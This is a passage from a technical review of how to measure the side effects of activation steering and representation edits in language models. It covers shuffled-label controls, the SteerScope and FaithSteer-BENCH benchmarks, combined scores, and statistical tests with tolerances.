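The results are much clearer with the smaller edits. Removing grammatical role by mean projection lowers accuracy by about 15 points, while removing 41 random directions lowers it by almost nothing. Giving the labels back restores accuracy to about 97%. BERT seems to use grammatical role, but the effect is about a sixth of what the original 87-point fall suggested.

### Shuffled concept labels

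Random directions don't control for how researchers find a steering vector. The difference between the average activations of any two groups of sentences will reflect whatever varies in those sentences, such as topic or length. To control for this, an evaluator swaps the labels within each pair of sentences with probability one half, then recomputes the direction in the same way. If directions computed from the swapped labels cause the same side effects as the real one, the side effects come from the sentences or the method and have little to do with the concept.

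Swapping labels makes the average difference vector much shorter, because the differences from individual pairs partly cancel. The evaluator therefore has to scale this vector back up, or it will look harmless only because it is short.

Scaling up the shuffled direction creates another problem, which Luo and colleagues call alignment leakage. Suppose every pair of sentences differs by exactly the same vector $d$. If 70 of 128 pairs keep their labels and 58 are swapped, the average is $(70-58)/128 \approx 0.09$ times $d$. After rescaling, this control is $d$ itself. If more than half of the pairs had been swapped, it would be $-d$. The more consistently the pairs express the concept, the more the shuffled direction resembles either the real edit or its reverse.

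Real pairs differ in less uniform ways, but the problem remains. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the real direction with length 1, the cosine between a shuffled direction and the real one has a standard deviation of roughly

$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\|d_i\|)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. In Qwen3-14B, the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for ordinary random directions, and a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Those most closely aligned with the real direction also had the largest effects (a rank correlation of 0.94).

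Four of the 320 shuffled directions changed behaviour more than the real direction did, enough for the real direction to fail the study's preset test. All four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, so they were hardly independent of the concept. Shuffled directions that still contain the concept would presumably also cause side effects similar to the real direction's, and an evaluator might wrongly blame the method for them.

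Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines alongside the result, which takes no extra runs of the model. In a later experiment they balanced the swaps by reversing the labels of eight pairs in every 16 and keeping the rest. This cancels whatever all the pairs have in common and leaves only their differences. Real directions beat all the controls in three of the four combinations of model and behaviour they tested this way.

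### Reconstructions and real inputs

Some edits change a feature in a sparse autoencoder and replace the hidden state with the resulting reconstruction. The reconstruction is imperfect, and in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues it changed the model's predictions even without an edit. The evaluator should therefore run the model with the original hidden state, with the plain reconstruction, and with the edited reconstruction. If accuracy is 60%, 55% and 53%, the autoencoder lowered it by 5 points and changing the feature lowered it by another 2. An experimenter studying the feature needs the 2-point figure, but a user of the edited model would see the full 7-point drop. The evaluator can avoid the 5-point loss by adding only the difference between the edited and plain reconstructions to the original hidden state. Edits that add a feature's direction to the hidden state don't have this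 problem.

Comparing the edited model's prediction with the unedited model's prediction on a real input helps separate side effects from proper consequences. Suppose a model predicts a restaurant's star rating from a review, and an edit changes the reviewer's opinion of the service from good to bad. The prediction falls from 4.2 stars to 2.9. Some of that fall is right, because bad service should lower a rating. If the unedited model predicts 3.4 stars for the same review with only the service comments rewritten, 0.8 of the fall is a proper consequence and the other 0.5 is excess.

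This baseline needs matched pairs of inputs, and a careless rewrite may change more than the concept. It also uses the model's own behaviour as the standard. If the model overreacts to complaints about service, it will also overreact to the rewritten review, and an experimenter using this baseline will count the overreaction as a proper effect of changing the concept. That suits an experimenter who wants the edit to imitate a real change in the concept. Someone trying to correct the model would also need to know the right answer.

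### Prompting and fine-tuning

None of these baselines is enough to decide whether to steer at all. That decision requires producing the same behaviour in another way and comparing the side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a test suite called SteerScope. It covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

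The task was to make the models bring a given concept into their replies to everyday instructions, for up to 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept. Eleven metrics measured side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, both also rated from 0 to 2
- accuracy on MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions)
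- accuracy in following precise formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones

The researchers divided each metric's decline from the unedited model by that metric's range. The composite side effect is the average of the eleven results, so 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their range. For methods with an adjustable strength, they plotted the composite against concept expression at up to 14 strengths.

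On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. The best-known steering method tested was A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At its selected strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

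Yang and colleagues also tested 50 of the concepts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and the separate ratings show where the methods differ. Each figure in the table is the change from the unedited model on prompts in the same language, which matters because the unedited model may already write worse in Korean than in English. DiffMean steers along the difference of averages. In the main prompting method, another language model writes a short instruction to include the concept, and that instruction goes before the user's request.

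| Model and method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2B, DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
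| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9B, DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

DiffMean did worse than prompting on every measure. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but its responses were less faithful to the user's request. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, did worse than prompting on all three English ratings in the larger model. In the smaller model, it gained slightly more concept expression than prompting (1.08) but lost nearly three times as much relevance (0.30).

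The gain in concept expression mostly carried over to other languages, but the side effects tended to grow. Of the 13 methods with a clear overall benefit in English on the smaller model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. Of the 15 such methods on the larger model, 14 lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency. Prompting's loss of relevance also roughly doubled on both models, but it was much smaller to begin with. An evaluator who computes a direction from English examples and tests it only in English is therefore likely to underestimate its side effects.

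SteerScope also has a shuffled-label control, which applies DiffMean to randomly divided examples. On the smaller model, this control changed concept expression, relevance and fluency by about 0.01 or less in English. That suggests DiffMean's damage depends on the concept labels, provided the shuffled vectors were of similar length to the real ones. In another check, weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores, and for some methods the gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the direction. If any weak steering improved scores, the reversed direction would have improved them too, so those gains came from the particular direction.

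### Comparing methods at equal efficacy

The A-PSR result doesn't yet show that A-PSR is worse than prompting, because A-PSR also does more of what the user asked for. Side effects usually rise with efficacy, so a method can look harmful just because the evaluator ran it at a higher strength.

Suppose a steering method has the following curve, and a prompt produces a concept gain of 1.0 with a side effect of 0.06.

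| Strength | Concept gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| High | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Steering has twice the side effect of the prompt at high strength and a sixth of it at low strength. Neither comparison is fair, because steering and the prompt produce different gains. At equal gain, steering has the smaller side effect, 0.04 against 0.06. Dividing the side effect by the gain doesn't make the comparison fair, because steering's ratio rises with its strength, from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.08.

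Many studies tune each method separately to its own best setting, which leaves the methods at different levels of efficacy. SteerScope's curves are more informative because they allow a comparison at essentially equal efficacy. If a method has a larger composite than the prompt at a concept gain just above the prompt's, the method is worse. Yang and colleagues found this for every activation steering method that exceeded the prompt's concept gain.

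Their finding is weaker evidence about methods that never reach the prompt's level of efficacy, or about users who want only a hint of the concept. A steering method could still have fewer side effects at low efficacy. We can test this by comparing it with a prompt used on only some requests. Using the prompt on a third of requests would produce a third of its average gain and a third of its average loss. On the smaller Gemma model, matching DiffMean's English gain of 0.31 would take the prompt on about 33% of requests, and the average loss of relevance would be 0.04, compared with 0.27 for DiffMean. On the larger model, the loss would be 0.02, compared with 0.38 for DiffMean. This mixture isn't a perfect substitute, because a strong mention of the concept in one reply out of three is different from a faint one in every reply. But the gap in relevance is so large that this difference is unlikely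 to reverse the result.

The evaluator can also hold side effects equal and compare efficacy, as matching random directions by KL does. This is more practical when a user has already decided how much damage to allow.

### How far the result for prompting extends

A defender of steering can reply that a user can raise a steering multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 but can't adjust the strength of a written instruction in the same way. Yang and colleagues accept this, and consider steering useful because its adjustable strength lets it reach high efficacy. On the smaller model, neither prompting method reached A-PSR's gain of 1.31.

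Wording does provide some control over strength, though. The study's simpler prompt tells the model to express the concept even if the answer stops making sense. On the larger model it produced a gain of 1.45, more than A-PSR's, but its loss of relevance was 0.51, compared with 0.04 for the main prompt. On the smaller model it was worse than the main prompt at both expressing the concept and staying relevant. So rewording a prompt can change the strength a lot, but not smoothly or predictably. Being able to adjust an edit's strength finely is useful only if the strengths between those the available prompts produce have acceptable side effects, and the evaluator has to measure that from the curve.

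A more serious limitation is that both models are small and belong to the same family. The methods that act at a single layer all used layer 20, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but halfway through the larger one. Another layer might have suited some of them better. Going from 2 to 9 billion parameters narrowed the gap in relevance between A-PSR and prompting from 0.37 to 0.16, but A-PSR's loss was still about five times that of prompting, and its composite side effect didn't shrink. Sprejer and colleagues' tests on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters also favoured prompting, but the comparison wasn't at equal efficacy, because the prompts changed behaviour much less than steering did.

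The choice of task may matter more than the size of the models. A chatbot can easily mention a concept on request, so that task favours prompting. Prompting would be a much weaker competitor where the instructions themselves are the problem, as in the Llama-3.3-70B study, where steering had to restore honesty under a system prompt that told the model to lie. An experimenter who wants to know what a hidden layer represents also can't replace the edit with a prompt, and needs the random, shuffled and real-input baselines instead.

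## How much side effect is acceptable?

After a side effect has been measured against the right baseline, someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. A loss of 2 points on MMLU may not matter in a chatbot that suggests birthday messages, but it may matter a great deal in one that answers questions about medicines. Researchers have set a fixed limit, combined efficacy and side effects into one score, or published the results at every edit strength and left the choice to the user. All three approaches need enough data to tell a small loss from a large one.

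### Fixed limits

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses one strength for each steering method on held-out data and keeps it for every later test, because someone running a steered model is unlikely to readjust the strength for each new kind of prompt. The edit then has to meet six limits. All the questions are multiple-choice, and the target questions have two options.

| What they measure | Limit |
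|---|---|
| Average probability of the target answer | at least 0.70 |
| Rise in that probability | at least 0.15 |
| Rise in accuracy on the target questions | at least 5 points |
| Variance across questions | at most 0.020 |
| Loss of accuracy on four general tests, including MMLU | at most 2 points |
| Share of the target probability that remains under altered prompts, in the worst case | at least 80% |

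Only the 2-point limit concerns side effects, and it applies only to ordinary prompts. An edit could meet that limit and still cause the losses that Goyal and Daumé found when they added a distracting passage.

The published pass-or-fail results cover edits to refusal in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Steering along the average difference between paired examples stayed within the 2-point limit on all four models, while steering along a probe's weight vector exceeded it on all four. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first method raised general accuracy by 1.5 points and the second lowered it by 11. None of the eight combinations of method and model met all six limits.

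Part of the second method's failure may come from the rule for choosing the strength. The formula picks whichever strength gives the most control over the target, with no term for side effects (although the paper also mentions balancing strength against coherence). A weaker edit might have passed. To find the best acceptable edit, an evaluator would put the limits into the choice itself:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ \text{efficacy}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss}_j(\alpha) \le \tau_j \ \text{ for every non-target output } j$$

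where $\tau_j$ is the tolerance for output $j$, fixed before the test.

The limit for altered prompts can also favour a steered model that gives the target answer a lower probability on ordinary prompts. Only the difference of averages on Gemma-7B met the limit. Its worst result came from questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The probability of the target answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48, or 83% of its original value. With the same method on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the probability fell from 0.75 to 0.48, or 64%, which missed the limit. Both models ended up roughly at the level of guessing, and Gemma passed because its probability on ordinary prompts was lower.

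Ding and colleagues chose conservative values for all the cutoffs based on the distribution of scores on development data. The cutoffs therefore depend on what existing methods achieve rather than on what a user can tolerate. The significance of a 2-point drop also depends on the starting score. On a four-option test, a drop from 27% to 25% removes all of the model's advantage over guessing, while a drop from 90% to 88% leaves most of its knowledge intact but produces a fifth more errors.

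Other researchers limit the strength of an edit to a range in which the model still works normally. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a "sweet spot" of strengths at which steering features in a Claude model shifted its social biases without much loss of capability. In their work on removing refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) rejected candidate directions that changed the model's output on harmless prompts by more than a set cutoff, measured by KL divergence.

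*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* limits the range of steering strengths to those at which text has not started to degenerate. Perplexity may rise by at most 20%, and the unique-content ratio must be at least 0.3, which excludes very repetitive text. In Gemma-3-4B, the range was 7.5 times as wide for some directions as for others, so a strength that is safe for one edit may be far too high for another.

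Every sampled response had to pass, so the range depends on how many responses the researchers sample. If 1% of responses degenerate at some strength, that strength has an 82% chance of passing with 20 responses and a 13% chance with 200. With a limit on the share of bad responses, such as "fewer than 1 in 100", the range would not shrink as the sample grew. Both the 20% and the 0.3 look like conventions, and neither prevents the 22 to 33 side effects per edit that the study found inside the range.

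A limit can also have a sensible reference point without limiting the side effect the user cares about. Siu and colleagues' KL limit of 0.1 nats is close to the shift caused by rounding model weights to 4 bits, which many people accept to save memory. But shifts of the same size can affect accuracy very differently, as in Felicio's maths experiment, so someone who cares about accuracy needs a limit on accuracy loss.

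### Combined scores

A combined score lets an evaluator rank edits and strengths without setting any limit. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, set the task that SteerScope later adopted, with the same ratings from 0 to 2 for concept expression ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($R$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{C} + \tfrac{1}{R} + \tfrac{1}{F}}$$

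and is zero if any of the ratings is zero. For each of 500 concepts, they try 14 strengths on ten instructions. They pick the strength with the highest score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

The choice of mean matters most for edits that do very little. An edit that does nothing has an efficacy of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0.5 with RAVEL's arithmetic mean and 0 with a harmonic mean. Canby and colleagues' reliability is also a harmonic mean, but "no edit" scored 0.42 in the two-probe example because completeness was already 0.27 before any edit. The invented ratings below compare the two means across a range of edit strengths.

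| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Low | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| High | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.04 |

The four rows have almost the same arithmetic mean, and by that measure the unedited model scores better than the strongest edit. The harmonic mean separates the rows clearly. The medium strength scores best on both means, but relevance has fallen by a quarter of its scale at that strength, and neither mean shows whether a user would accept that.

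The formula also treats the three ratings as equally important. A reply rated 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency scores 1.5, and so does a reply rated 2, 1 and 2. The first reply expresses the concept only faintly but does what the user asked, while the second expresses it fully but only loosely addresses the request. Many users would prefer the first, because a weak effect would bother them less than an answer that strays from their question.

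Combining the ratings for each reply and then averaging over replies, as Yang and colleagues do when they use this score, is better than averaging each rating first. Suppose a steered model always writes fluently, but half its replies express the concept perfectly and ignore the instruction, while the other half follow the instruction perfectly and leave out the concept. Combining the ratings reply by reply gives a score of zero, which is appropriate because no reply was any good. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

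In Wu and colleagues' tests, the average scores over two layers in each of two models were 0.89 for prompting, 0.54 for the best steering method, and 0.24 for steering with the difference of averages. A score of 0.24 could mean that the edit rarely produced the concept or that it ruined the replies. Their plots of the separate ratings are more informative. For every method, relevance fell steadily as strength increased. In the earlier layers, concept expression rose at first and then fell, so beyond a certain strength the edit did worse on both ratings, and a weaker edit would be better however a user weighs them.

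Combining many side effects into one number can hide a severe loss in one of them. Yang and colleagues' composite gives equal weight to eleven metrics. If an edit lowers one metric by 40% of its range and leaves the other ten unchanged, the composite is $0.4/11 \approx 0.036$, the same as if the edit had lowered every metric by 3.6% of its range.

Opposite changes can also cancel. Suppose an edit makes a model comply with 20% more of the harmful requests in a test and refuse 20% fewer of the harmless ones. Together, the two changes add nothing to the composite, although the model has become much less safe. This combination is quite likely, since an edit that weakens refusal in general would produce both.

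An average can hide losses on individual tests, even when there are only four. When Ding and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B-Chat along a probe's weight vector, accuracy averaged over eight target behaviours fell by 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4 points on three tests and rose by 1.4 points on MMLU. The mean loss is 1.7 points, which would meet a 2-point limit even though the losses on three of the four tests exceed it.

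Changing the weights is one way to check whether an average is misleading. Yang and colleagues recalculated their composite with a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat the main prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, another method did so in less than 0.2% of draws on either model. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, this rose to 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. The comparison with prompting doesn't depend much on equal weighting, though a user who cares about only one or two metrics would do better to look at those directly. This check can't show that any of the methods, including prompting, has acceptable side effects. To judge that, an evaluator needs a separate limit for each important output, and can then use an average to choose among the edits that meet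 all of them.

### Publishing the whole curve

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that results at one strength per method don't capture the tradeoff between efficacy and side effects. An evaluator can instead publish both measurements at every strength. On the made-up curve from the previous section, a user with a tolerance of 0.05 would choose the medium strength, which gives a concept gain of 1.0 and a side effect of 0.04. A user with a tolerance of 0.01 would choose the low strength and accept half the gain, so no single published limit or recommended strength would suit both users.

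If a curve's side-effect axis is an average of eleven metrics, the user can't see which metric caused a rise, so the evaluator should draw a separate curve for every output that might matter. With dozens of non-target outputs, the curves become hard to read, and most people who use a steered chatbot will never look at them. In practice, a developer picks a default from the curves, so publishing them passes the decision to the developer, who still has to set a tolerance for side effects.

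The curve should also show how uncertain each point is. Yang and colleagues draw 95% intervals by resampling the concepts 5,000 times. This is better than resampling individual answers, because their MMLU figures come from 20 questions for each of 500 concepts, and the 20 answers for a concept aren't independent when a bad edit affects them all. The intervals leave out variation from retraining the edits, generating new replies and rating them again. Ratings can vary a lot. In a check of the same rating method that Yang and colleagues cite, human raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.57 with one another, and the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs. Small gaps between curves that depend on these ratings are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

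### "No significant drop" is not "no drop"

Papers often report that steering caused no significant drop in accuracy. This means only that the measured drop could be due to chance, and on a small test even a large drop could be.

Suppose an unedited and an edited model both have a true accuracy of 62%, and each answers its own random sample of $n = 500$ questions. The standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38/500}$, or 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that, or 3.1 points, so the two scores will differ by up to about 6 points in 95% of such tests. If an edit really lowered accuracy by 4 points, an evaluator would probably report no significant drop. With 50 questions per model, the 95% range widens from 6 points to 19.

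Ding and colleagues report target-behaviour accuracies that are all multiples of 2 points, which suggests 50 questions per behaviour. If so, an edit needs only three more right answers to meet their 5-point requirement. An edit that flipped ten answers at random, with gains and losses equally likely, would meet the requirement 17% of the time.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much sharper, because hard questions then lower both scores alike. Only the answers that change contain information about the edit. If the edited model gains $b$ correct answers and loses $c$, the change in accuracy and its standard error are

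$$\hat d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 15 answers gained and 20 lost out of 500, the change is −1.0 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The 95% margin is 2.3 points, so the interval runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.3. The separate samples gave a margin of 6 points with the same number of questions.

This interval includes zero, so the drop is not significant by the usual test. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the loss is smaller than the tolerance, which is more useful to know. The starting assumption is that the loss is at least as large as the tolerance, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it. In practice, the edit passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the tolerance. Here the interval extends to a loss of 3.3 points, so the edit passes with a 5-point tolerance but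 fails with a 2-point tolerance, even though the measured loss is only 1 point.

The edit failed because 500 questions were too few to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The true loss may be smaller. If answers kept changing at the same rates, the evaluator would need about 2,700 questions to pass. Evaluators can pass the usual test by collecting little data, because a wide interval nearly always includes zero, but a wide interval makes the edit fail a non-inferiority test.

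An experimenter may object to gains as much as losses, since either could mean that the edit changed something other than the target concept. An equivalence test checks for both by requiring the interval to lie between the tolerance for losses and the tolerance for gains. The test is still lenient because it measures only the net change. In the example, accuracy moved by 1 point, but 35 answers (7% of the total) switched between right and wrong.

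### Testing many outputs, edits and strengths

The more outputs an evaluator checks, the more likely at least one will appear to change by chance. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an edit with no side effects has a 64% chance of appearing to have at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but with thousands of tests this misses many real effects.

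*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m}$$

and reports the first $k$ effects. The study tested 3,432 pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. Without a correction, chance alone could have produced about 170 significant results. With it, the study reported 1,124, of which it should expect no more than about 56 to be false.

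The correction makes the reported effects more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the other 2,308 entries are zero. The study treats them as zero, although the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.10 on a four-point scale. Many of them could be real effects of 0.05 or 0.08. To tell whether an edit left a behaviour unchanged, a reader needs an interval for the edit's effect on that behaviour. A stricter correction wouldn't help, because it would cause more real side effects to be counted as zero.

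To claim that an edit is acceptable on all 20 outputs, the evaluator can run a non-inferiority test on each at the 5% level and approve the edit only if it passes every one. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons. If any output has truly lost more than its tolerance, the edit can be approved only if that output passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good edit can fail by chance on any of the 20, so each output needs plenty of data.

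Trying many edits brings the problem back. If 20 edits all have a loss exactly at the tolerance, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is again a 64% chance that at least one does. The evaluator should therefore retest the selected edit on new data before reporting that it passed.

The same applies to choosing a strength. If 14 strengths all have a true accuracy of 62% and each is tested on its own 500 questions, the best will score nearly 66% on average, through luck alone. Testing them all on the same questions reduces this exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues avoid it by choosing the strength on five instructions and scoring it on five others, though five instructions are few for choosing among 14 strengths. Ding and colleagues also choose on separate data. Yang and colleagues choose on the full set of evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this may make the results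 at the chosen strength look somewhat too good.

### Letting the stakes set the tolerance

A tolerance should reflect what a side effect would cost. Suppose an edit improves the target behaviour in a share $g$ of replies, each improvement is worth $v$, and each additional wrong answer costs $k$. The edit does more good than harm only if the loss of accuracy is below

$$\tau = \frac{g\,v}{k}$$

If the edit improves 10% of replies, and a wrong answer is five times as bad as an improvement is good, the break-even loss is 2 points. That happens to match the limit in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, but only for a user with these values. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad, as it might be in a medical chatbot, the break-even loss is 0.2 points.

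Side effects should never exceed the break-even point, and the tolerance should often be much lower. The formula assumes that improvements can compensate for errors, which is hard to defend when they affect different people. If steering makes a chatbot friendlier but also more willing to help with harmful requests, its users get the benefit and other people may suffer the harm. The developer should set a separate, low tolerance for help with harmful requests and not raise it in exchange for more friendliness.

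Checking a low tolerance takes many test questions. If an edit changes 7% of answers with no net effect, an evaluator needs at least 67,000 questions to confirm that the loss is below 0.2 points. If the edit changes only 0.5% of answers, about 4,800 questions are enough. This is a practical reason to prefer conditional steering and other edits that leave most unrelated inputs alone, because a developer can verify them with a test of realistic size. No test, however large, can confirm that an edit meets a tolerance of zero unless the edit is off for the inputs in question.

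An experimenter has no users to protect, so the tolerance should depend on the size of the effect under study. Suppose editing a bird's wing colour changes the predicted probability of a species by 0.20, but also shifts the reading for beak shape. If shifting beak shape alone by the same amount changes the probability by 0.02, the side effect could account for about a tenth of the result, and the conclusion about wing colour still holds. If it changes the probability by 0.15, the side effect could account for most of the result, and the experiment is very weak evidence about wing colour, even if the shift in the beak reading looked small.
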